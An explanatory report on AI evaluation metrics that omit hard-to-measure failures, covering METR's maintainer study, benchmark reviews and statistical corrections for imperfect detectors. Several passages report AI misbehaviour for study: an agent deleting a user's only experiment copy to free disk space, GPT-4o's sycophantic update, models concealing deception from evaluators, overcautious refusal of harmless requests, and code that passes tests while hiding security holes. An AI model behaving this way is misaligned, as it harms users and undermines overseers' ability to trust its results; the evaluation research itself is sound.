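# Choosing evaluation metrics when important failures are hard to measure

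## What an evaluation metric leaves out, and why

To evaluate an AI system, an evaluator gives it a set of tasks, records what it does and uses a scoring rule to turn the record into a number, the metric. Developers use the metric to decide whether a new version is ready for release, and buyers use it to choose between products. The usual metric for a coding assistant is the share of programming tasks on which its code passes automatic tests; for a chatbot, it might be the share of exam questions it answers correctly. NIST, the US standards agency, describes automated tests of this kind as a common measurement instrument, useful when an organisation is short of time or expertise, but adds that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

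No metric covers everything a system does, and most omissions are harmless. A translation test, for example, can leave out arithmetic. An omission becomes a problem when it is a failure that users would care about a great deal, left out only because it was hard to measure. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs of AI agents, systems that work through many-step tasks on their own. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it cleared the largest directory it could find. This deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. The automatic check still scored the run as solved because the finished project was in order.

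### Definitions and notation

The *target* is what the evaluator cares about, such as the total harm that a system's errors would cause in use. Nobody observes the target directly. *Position* (2025), a paper that treats AI evaluation as a problem of social-science measurement, adopts a scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The scheme starts with a broad idea such as safety, narrows it to an explicit definition, adds an instrument such as a benchmark or an automatic classifier, and ends with the numbers that the instrument produces. Keeping these levels separate lets people argue about the definition without also arguing about the instrument.

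A *failure mode* is one distinct way in which a system can go wrong, such as deleting a user's files or inventing a citation. A *component* is one part of a metric, usually the measurement of one failure mode. A *composite* is a weighted sum of several components. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 61.2% treated what they measured as a combination of several abilities or qualities. It advises benchmark designers to measure these separately. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of techniques for improving AI-written code, goes further. It reports correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security side by side and never merges them, which keeps information that a single score would lose. But a buyer choosing between two assistants will still have to weigh security against correctness, and a composite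 at least makes the weights explicit.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of something that can't be measured. For example, the pass rate on automatic tests is a proxy for how useful code is.

Measurements also contain error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models to grade other models' output, defines measurement error as the gap between the observed score and the concept that the score should represent. This gap consists of *bias*, which remains however much data the evaluator collects, and *noise*, which is random and averages out with more data. A luggage scale that always reads two kilos too high has a bias, and weighing the same suitcase a hundred times will not reveal it. If the reading also varies by a few hundred grams from one weighing to the next, that variation is noise, and averaging the hundred readings will remove nearly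 all of it.

Some notation makes this compact. Number the failure modes, and write Yᵢ for the true number of failures of mode i per 1,000 tasks and wᵢ for the harm that one such failure does. The target is the total harm:

V = Σ wᵢYᵢ, summed over all failure modes.

A lower V is better. The weights are value judgements, which data can inform but not settle. The evaluator never sees Yᵢ itself, only a measurement of it:

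Xᵢ = Yᵢ + eᵢ.

Here eᵢ is the measurement error. Its average over many repetitions of the test is the bias, and its scatter around that average is the noise. Finally, a metric M uses only some of the measurements:

M = Σ wᵢXᵢ, summed over the failure modes that the evaluator has chosen to include.

Leaving a failure mode out of M has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, the weight an evaluator would choose if they thought the failure was harmless.

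### Why a failure is hard to measure

Failures drop out of metrics for five main reasons, and several of them can apply to the same failure.

People sometimes disagree about what would count as the failure. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) notes that "reasoning", "fairness" and "creativity" each have several reasonable definitions, which makes it unclear what an evaluator should measure. Most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed defined their subject, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, including those of "harmlessness". A chatbot that refuses to discuss drug doses may be harmless by one definition but not by another that counts failing to help a worried parent as a harm. Detailed guidelines reduce such disagreements but don't end them. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who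 rated the model's answers to people in distress agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable in only 71% to 77% of cases.

A failure can be defined clearly enough to measure and still go unmeasured because nobody has built a test for it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour already discouraged this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Results from the existing tests and from a trial with a small number of users looked good. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no number to set against the good results, and the company went ahead with the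 release. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

Even when a metric exists for a failure, it may miss some cases. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) call a failure in AI-written code explicit if the code does not parse or fails its tests, and silent if the code passes those checks but still has a security hole. In one case, an agent had to repair a program that built a system command from text supplied by outsiders, which lets an attacker insert commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The repair passed because the tests contained only harmless inputs. Bai and colleagues confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The true number could be higher, because reviewers read only the repairs that an automatic security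 check had flagged and would not have seen any holes it missed.

Comparing an automatic check with a *reference measure*, the slow or expensive measurement that evaluators treat as closest to the truth, shows how much the check misses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites such a comparison for code written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. CodeQL, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, found the weakness being studied in 18.46% of the samples, while people reading the same code found it in 73.84%. The program therefore caught at most a quarter of what the readers found. In runs of AI agents, Rahman and colleagues identified 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible, and a simple keyword scan missed 77% of the 65.

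A language model that reads the whole run can do better, but it may also flag correct runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to pick out the runs that contained a mistake, using runs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source software. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 31.7% of them. GPT-5.5 caught 82.0%, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were correct. Both kinds of error also occur in ordinary scoring code. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) explains that a checker for simulated robots may count a run as a success when the robot merely passes through the accepted position, or as a failure when the robot does the task in a way the checker's programmer did not foresee.

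A missed failure is more worrying when the system itself conceals it. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his doping well enough to look clean for years. Suppose developers change how they train a model and then detect fewer incidents of deception. The count would fall whether the model had become more honest or better at deceiving them.

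Rare failures are hard to measure even with an accurate test. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one such message. Failures are rarer still, since the model mishandles only some of these conversations. OpenAI warns that at such low rates, small differences in its method can noticeably change the reported numbers. It compares the problem to medical screening, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

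Some harm appears only after testing ends or in circumstances the test did not include. Kadam cites a study of software projects whose developers had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Development sped up greatly but temporarily, while code complexity and the number of warnings from automatic code checkers rose and stayed high. An evaluation in the first few weeks would have detected the faster development but little else. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that emotional dependence on a chatbot and the loss of a user's own skills build up over months, and that a fixed set of test questions before release cannot detect them even in principle. That is true of fixed questions, but a trial lasting several months could detect some of these harms if a developer were willing to wait. Waiting would not help with uses that nobody has thought of yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*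 (2026) says that people use AI systems in so many ways that evaluators cannot design pre-release tests for every way the systems might fail.

It matters which of these reasons applies, because the obvious remedy, running more tests, helps mainly with rarity. Ten times as many tasks will give a steadier estimate of a rare failure, but they won't supply a missing definition or test, or reduce the bias of a detector that misses many failures.

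### Stating how good a system is, and putting systems in order

People use a score for two purposes. One is to estimate how good a system is, for example what share of its answers they can rely on. A score suited to this purpose has good *calibration*, meaning that among all the cases with a given score, the average true value matches the score. The other purpose is *ranking*, which is finding out only which of two systems is better.

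A metric can rank systems correctly even when the scores themselves are wrong. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The pass rate therefore greatly overstates how much usable work the agents deliver. METR does not treat the gap as a basic limit on what the agents can do, because the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, could not revise their work after comments as a human programmer would. If maintainers would reject about the same share of every agent's work, the pass rate still ranks the agents correctly.

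Evaluators sometimes give up calibration on purpose. OpenAI tests its models on mental-health conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. On one such set of more than 1,000 conversations, an updated GPT-5 scored 92% and its predecessor 27%. The difference is good evidence that the update behaves better in hard cases, but OpenAI says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The 27% score therefore does not mean that the older version mishandled 73% of all conversations about mental health.

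A metric whose scores are too high or too low still ranks systems reliably only if the error is similar for all of them, and the error from leaving out a failure may differ between systems. Santos de Moura and colleagues had 32 models write short programs, then ran each program through ordinary tests and against an attack. Among the newest flagship models, between 13% and 28% of the programs worked but were insecure. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest share of such programs. The smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote working programs less often, by about five percentage points, but its programs both worked and withstood the attack just as often. Leaderboards rank coding models mainly by whether their code works, and the larger model is ahead on that measure.

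### Two assistants, an invented example

An example with made-up numbers shows how leaving out a type of failure can reverse a ranking. Two assistants, A and B, each carry out 1,000 tasks. Some of their failures are visible, meaning the user or an automatic test notices them at once. Others are hidden because the result looks like a success, and the damage is discovered later, if at all. Each visible failure causes 1 unit of harm, and each hidden failure causes 10.

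| Per 1,000 tasks | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures (cost 1 each) | 200 | 150 |
| Hidden failures (cost 10 each) | 5 | 15 |
| True cost, V | 250 | 300 |
| Metric that counts only visible failures, M | 200 | 150 |

Assistant A does less harm. An evaluator who counts only visible failures sees 200 for A and 150 for B, and will choose B.

Suppose also that we have a detector for hidden failures that examines one task at a time. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real failures that it flags, is 40%. Its *specificity*, the share of failure-free tasks that it leaves unflagged, is 99%. The detector therefore misses 60% of hidden failures and wrongly flags 1% of failure-free tasks. The number of flagged tasks has to be corrected for both kinds of error before it can serve as a count of hidden failures.

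## How a left-out failure distorts scores, rankings and trends

The evaluator who chose assistant B did the arithmetic correctly but left out hidden failures, and B's 10 extra hidden failures outweighed its lead on visible ones. Such an omission can mislead an evaluator about how good a system is, which of two systems is better, or whether a system is improving. It doesn't always cause all three errors, and algebra shows when each occurs.

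### Levels, rankings and trends

Let K be the harm from the failure modes that the metric includes, and U the harm from those it leaves out. Then

V = K + U.

Suppose for the moment that the evaluator counts the included failures without error, so that M equals K. The error in the score is then

V − M = U.

The metric understates the total harm by the harm it omits, which is 50 units for A and 150 for B. Over a group of systems, the average error is the average omitted harm. Omission therefore biases the metric, and a longer test does not reduce that bias.

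For a ranking, only differences between systems matter:

V(A) − V(B) = [K(A) − K(B)] + [U(A) − U(B)].

In the example, A does 50 units more measured harm than B but 100 units less omitted harm, so A is 50 units better overall. The metric ranks two systems wrongly only when the one with less measured harm has more omitted harm, and the omitted gap is larger than the measured gap. If B had only 4 more hidden failures than A, the omitted gap would be 40 units and B would be the better choice. The ranking reverses when B has more than 5 extra hidden failures. This threshold is useful when nobody can measure the omitted failure.

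An omitted cost, however large, does not change the ranking if it is the same for every system. If both assistants had 15 hidden failures, their true costs would be 350 and 300. The metric would understate each by 150 units but still correctly rank B first. The ranking also stays correct if systems with more visible failures tend to have more hidden ones, because the difference in hidden costs then adds to the measured difference.

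A metric that misses the same number of failures in both assistants can still mislead someone who uses the scores for more than ranking them. The metric shows B doing 25% less harm than A, but the reduction is only 14% once each assistant's 15 hidden failures are counted. A company that relies on the metric to reject any assistant with total harm above 200 would release B by mistake.

The same reasoning applies to one system over time:

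change in V = change in K + change in U.

Suppose B's developers release a new version with 110 visible failures and 20 hidden ones. The metric improves from 150 to 110, but the true cost rises from 300 to 310. If hidden failures had stayed at 15, the true cost would have fallen by 40, as the metric did.

Many AI metrics are pass rates. When the tests omit a requirement, work is usable only if it passes them and also meets that requirement. Let p be the share of tasks on which a system's work passes the tests, and q the share of that passing work that also meets the omitted requirement. The share of usable work is then p × q. If p rises from 40% to 60% in a year while q stays at one half, usable work rises from 20% to 30%. Usable work can therefore grow more slowly than the pass rate, in percentage points, without any decline in quality.

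### Construct underrepresentation

Psychologists and educational testers call this fault *construct underrepresentation*, meaning that a test covers only part of the construct, the quality it is supposed to measure. A textbook chapter, *Unified validity and threats*, distinguishes this from misrepresentation, in which something other than the construct affects the score. For example, a driving test underrepresents driving ability if it has no motorway section, and misrepresents it if learners can fail for bad handwriting.

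Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that judging a test means judging how people interpret and use its scores, including the social consequences. By that standard, the same omission can be acceptable in one use and serious in another. A programmer who wants to know how often an assistant will interrupt her work may need only a count of visible failures, but that count is not enough for a bank that will bear the consequences of the hidden ones.

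A benchmark can have both faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark designed to improve on SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some had tests that checked too little (underrepresentation), so incomplete work could pass, which makes scores too high. Others had tests that required details the instructions never mentioned, so correct work could fail, which makes scores too low. An evaluator who knows only that a benchmark is flawed therefore can't tell whether to adjust its scores up or down.

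### How far tests and maintainers disagree

METR's study of AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified is the most direct measurement of a failure left out of an AI evaluation. The benchmark contains 500 issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source projects, and an automated grader runs tests to decide whether each is solved. In practice, a change enters a project only if a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, agrees to merge it.

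METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, that five AI models had written for 95 of the 500 issues. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, with two exceptions. They did not have the automatic checks that normally run on a proposed change, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches, which favored the AI models.

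Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, became an adjusted score of 50%. METR counted every patch that failed the automated tests as a rejection. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected valid work.

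On the adjusted scale, the automated grader scored the models 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers did. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, was 2.7 points, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Repeating the adjustment with those two values gives gaps of roughly 16 and 30 points. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than it looks, but there is little doubt that it exists. The gap also appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest.

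The evidence on trends is much weaker. The automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could be chance. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, which removed GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, too imprecise to show whether the trends differ. In scikit-learn, the difference went the other way. If the difference is real, it need not mean that the models' code was getting worse, because the maintainers' scores would also rise more slowly if a constant share of the patches that passed automated grading were acceptable.

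Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* looked only at the merge rates in METR's data. In a 2026 newsletter, the same author concluded that mergeable code apparently showed no trend in 2025. The author admits to being a pessimist who treats a slight upward trend as no trend. Only four of METR's models came out in 2025, which is too few to tell slow progress from none.

METR cautions that the agents had no chance to revise their patches, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems with code quality. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and METR warns that later models might do better or worse.

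### Later work on merging

The closest later work, *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), describes a benchmark for which open-source maintainers wrote both the coding tasks and the rules for judging them. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Some of the rules are blockers, which cover faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the patch, and a solution that breaks any of them scores zero. In one task, the model had to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The program behaved correctly, so an ordinary test would have passed it, but the maintainer had made this fault a blocker because a later change to the function could split the message.

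When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the highest score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. These figures are already old because Cognition has since moved its public leaderboard to version 2.0, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks.

FrontierCode shows that developers can put at least part of an omitted quality into a metric if they are willing to spend the time. Each task took its author more than 40 hours. FrontierCode does not replicate METR's study, because maintainers write the rules in advance and programs and a language model apply them, so no maintainer reviews each patch. The scores also don't show how the same patches would have done on tests alone, so they give no new estimate of METR's gap.

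A maintainer's approval can also miss failures. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement on the main workload, but nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Many of the changes came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases the tests also passed on the original code, so they could not show whether the change worked. To catch such tests, FrontierCode runs an agent's tests on the original code and requires them to fail.

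The maintainers' judgements in METR's study are therefore a better reference measure than the automated tests, but still an imperfect one, because they also miss some of the failures that the tests leave out.

### How common omission is

Bean and colleagues also found that fewer than 10% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Only 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, and only 53.4% gave any evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure.

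A benchmark can leave out a failure because of where its questions came from. AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on AIME questions would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate. The review covers papers from leading academic conferences up to 2024, so it misses benchmarks that AI companies publish on their own. For most papers, one expert did the main reading. When two experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

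*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 tested only known risks with triggers fixed in advance, such as a set list of prompts meant to get a model to break its safety rules. Another 33 searched for new ways to trigger kinds of failure that researchers already understood. Only two looked for failures that nobody had foreseen.

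A benchmark can reasonably be narrow, and 170 narrow benchmarks may together cover a lot of ground. But readers need to know the limits of each one, and only 72 of the 210 listed the risks they left out.

Yu and colleagues also found that most safety benchmarks ignore how bad a failure is. For 166 benchmarks, the main result was a simple pass or fail rate, and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. A metric that counts a rude reply and instructions for making a weapon as one failure each gives them equal weight, whether or not its designers intended that.

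### Do omitted qualities follow measured ones?

A reasonable defence of partial benchmarks is that abilities tend to go together. A model that is better at mathematics is usually better at law and programming too. If the qualities a benchmark leaves out improve along with those it measures, the model that scores higher will usually be better on the omitted qualities too, and the ranking will be right. The strength of this link is a regression slope, which also matters for calibration.

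*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The results support the defence fairly well for capabilities. Rankings on knowledge benchmarks often agreed with rankings on reasoning benchmarks as closely as two reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other, so an evaluator who left out one of these abilities would usually still get a similar order.

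This is less reassuring for someone choosing between two leading models. The open models in the study had from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model whose count roughly indicates its size, and almost any sensible test across such a range will put the largest models near the top. But two leading models may be only a point or two apart on the measured quality, and then even a small difference in an omitted quality can reverse their order.

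Some of the agreement may also come from how benchmarks are scored. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks graded by a language model tended to rank models similarly, even when the benchmarks were supposed to measure different things.

The defence is much weaker for safety. Benchmarks with the same stated subject, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, often produced rankings with little or no relation to one another. A word like "bias" may cover several separate qualities, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are bad. But if the word does cover several qualities, a good score on one gives little information about the others. BBQ, a set of questions about ambiguous social situations, is often the only bias benchmark that AI companies report for a new model. Its accuracy rankings were closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other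 bias benchmarks.

Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A metric that counts only the harmful requests a model accepts leaves out these unnecessary refusals, so it will tend to rank overcautious models highest.

In programming, the evidence is mixed. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Its solutions passed the tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff read 15 of the patches, they judged that none was ready to merge. Faults that the tests did not cover were about as common in passing patches as in failing ones. Formatting problems, for example, appeared in 75% of the passing patches and 73% of the failing ones. If code quality followed test results, the passing patches should have been clearly better. Only four of the 15 patches had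 passed, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compares older and newer models. On the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 and the older Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108. For the 71 issues that both models solved, Sun and colleagues also checked the patches for security and maintenance problems, running time and memory use. The newer model's patches were not consistently better, and a comparison of two DeepSeek models gave the same result.

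This is evidence against the idea that omitted qualities improve along with the pass rate. The newer models' progress can still be real, because leaving out a problem that stays constant does not change the direction of the trend. Sun and colleagues' automatic checkers detected no change in most patches, but they may have missed differences that a maintainer would notice.

The reasons maintainers gave in METR's March 2026 study show how test scores can misstate progress from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with both the tests and the maintainers. Claude Opus 4 then passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them but were badly written, so the test score exaggerated the progress. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement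 was in code quality, which the tests do not measure, so the score missed much of the progress.

GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the two newest Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
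|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when models are judged by the tests, but it ties for last place when they are judged by the maintainers' decisions, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed only half as many tests. METR warns that the individual time horizon estimates are unstable, because the issues in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths and many of the time horizons lie outside it. A difference of a few minutes between two models may mean nothing. GPT-5's fall in the ranking is easier to believe because it fits the reasons maintainers gave for rejecting its patches, and those reasons don't depend on the time estimates.

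## Correcting for detectors that miss failures

An evaluator has to count hidden failures to include them in the metric. The detector in the running example catches 40% of them and wrongly flags 1% of failure-free tasks. An evaluator who knows both rates can estimate the number of failures from the number of flags.

### From flags to failures

Let r be the true rate of hidden failures and p the share of tasks that the detector flags. Some flags fall on real failures and others on failure-free tasks, so

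p = (r × sensitivity) + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity).

| Per 1,000 tasks | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden failures that the detector flags | 2 | 6 |
| Failure-free tasks that it flags | 9.95 | 9.85 |
| All flags | 11.95 | 15.85 |
| Total harm, counting each flag as a hidden failure | 319.5 | 308.5 |
| Hidden failures after correction | 5 | 15 |
| Total harm after correction | 250 | 300 |

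An evaluator who counts every flag as a hidden failure will still choose B, because the detector misses too many hidden failures. B has 10 more hidden failures than A but only 3.9 more flags, and the gap in flags would have to exceed 5 to outweigh B's advantage on visible failures. False flags have little effect on the comparison, since they add about 10 to each assistant's count and nearly cancel.

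Solving the equation for r gives the correction:

r = (p + specificity − 1) / J.

J is Youden's J, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A perfect detector has a J of 1. A detector with a J of zero flags failures and failure-free tasks at the same rate, so its flags don't help locate failures. In the example, J is 0.39, and A's corrected rate is (0.01195 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.39 = 0.005, or 5 failures per 1,000 tasks.

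Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs. They estimated the judge's error rates from a random 10% of the votes, corrected its verdicts on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. For all six models they studied, the correction brought the estimated win rate closer to the voters' own. However, the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

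### Why a weak detector makes the correction noisy

Dividing by J enlarges any chance error in the flag rate. With a J of 0.39, each error grows by a factor of 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Variance is the average squared error, so it grows by a factor of 1/J², or about 6.6. If J were half as large, the variance would be four times as large, and the evaluator would need four times as many tasks to get the same precision.

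Suppose the evaluator gives each assistant 1,000 tasks. A's flag count will typically fall about 3.4 above or below its average of 11.95. The correction turns that into an error of 8.8 hidden failures, when the true number is only 5. If the detector flags 8 tasks, the formula gives a negative number of failures. The estimated gap between the assistants has a standard error of 13.4, while the true gap is 10, so the corrected totals would put A and B in the wrong order roughly one time in three. The evaluator would need about 29,000 tasks per assistant for the expected gap to be twice its standard error.

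These figures assume that the evaluator knows the detector's error rates exactly. In practice, they come from a calibration set, a sample of tasks that people have labelled as failures or not. Lee and colleagues give a variance formula that allows for this. With failures coded as 1, it is

Var(r) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / J².

Here n is the number of tasks the detector has examined, Se and Sp are its sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled failures and labelled failure-free tasks. When failures are rare, (1 − r)² is close to 1, so it barely reduces the contribution of uncertainty about specificity. With 1,000 labelled failure-free tasks, this uncertainty alone gives A's estimate a standard error of about 8 hidden failures per 1,000. Running the detector on more tasks does not reduce this part of the error.

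*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to test whether a system's failure rate is below a set limit. In the running example, a limit of 10 hidden failures per 1,000 tasks corresponds to 13.9 flags per 1,000. The method then lowers the flag limit to allow for uncertainty in the detector's error rates, so the method rarely approves an unsafe system. In a simulation with 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts from a judge, every practical method did worse than an ideal one that knew the judge's error rates exactly.

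A better detector reduces these problems, and sometimes the detector only needs more information. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, had six language models judge AI agents' work on simulated patient records. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones, so J was about zero and no correction could have made the result usable. When the judges saw everything the agent did and every reply from the records system, J rose to 0.75.

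Even then, an evaluator might do better without the detector, because the human labels needed to measure its error rates could instead be used to estimate the failure rate directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when a detector is worth using. In the most favourable case, where half of all outputs are failures, a detector with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85%. At 5 failures per 1,000 outputs, their formula requires about 99.5%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval.

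Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with newer models in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They had eight models check one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. For only six of the 56 pairings, correcting the checker's verdicts would have taken fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers by hand. On MMMU-Pro, which adds images to the questions, this was not true for any pairing.

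A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answers about 80% of these questions correctly, so a judge that accepts nearly every answer will have high overall accuracy but catch few mistakes.

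### Starting from human labels instead

Prediction-powered inference starts from the failure rate that people find in a labelled sample, and uses the detector only to adjust it. The version that Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) present in *PPI++* can be written for a failure rate as

estimate = failure rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in the unlabelled tasks − flag rate in the labelled sample).

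Suppose reviewers label 400 of A's tasks and find 3 hidden failures, or 7.5 per 1,000. The detector flags 6 of the same 400 tasks, or 15 per 1,000, but only 11.95 per 1,000 in a much larger unlabelled set. The labelled sample seems to contain more suspicious tasks than usual, so the estimated failure rate should be a little below 7.5 per 1,000.

The number λ sets how much the method relies on the detector. At zero, the method ignores the detector, and at one, it is the original form of prediction-powered inference. PPI++ uses the value that makes the estimate least noisy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives this value as about r(1 − r)J / [p(1 − p)] for a detector that outputs only yes or no. For A, λ is 0.16, and the estimate falls from 7.5 to 7.0 failures per 1,000.

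Because λ shrinks along with J, a useless detector leaves the evaluator with the human estimate, which may be imprecise but whose variance does not grow without limit as J approaches zero. Rare failures limit the benefit, though. Even with unlimited unlabelled tasks, the detector in the example would reduce the variance of the human estimate by only about 6% for A and 14% for B.

PPI++ and the Rogan-Gladen correction also make different assumptions. PPI++ requires the labelled tasks to be a fair sample of the tasks under study. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if failures are more common in the labelled set than in the test, while the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased as long as the detector's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Filling the labelled set with known failures is a sensible way to measure sensitivity, but an evaluator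 who does this can then use only the Rogan-Gladen correction of the two.

### Sharing one calibration set between two models

The Rogan-Gladen correction can require fewer human labels than PPI++, which needs labels from each model. If the detector's error rates are the same for every model, an evaluator can measure them once and reuse them for each new model without more labels.

A small difference in the detector's error rates between assistants can invalidate the comparison. Suppose assistant A's writing style triggers more false alarms, so that the detector's specificity is 98% for A and 99% for B. A's flags rise from 11.95 to 21.9 per 1,000. An evaluator who assumes 99% for both will estimate that A has 30.5 hidden failures instead of 5, and a total harm of 505 compared with 300 for B.

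Fiedler studied this problem first in simulations and then with real models. In the paper, 1 means a correct answer, whereas in the running example it means a failure. So sensitivity in the paper is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Swapping the labels does not change J.

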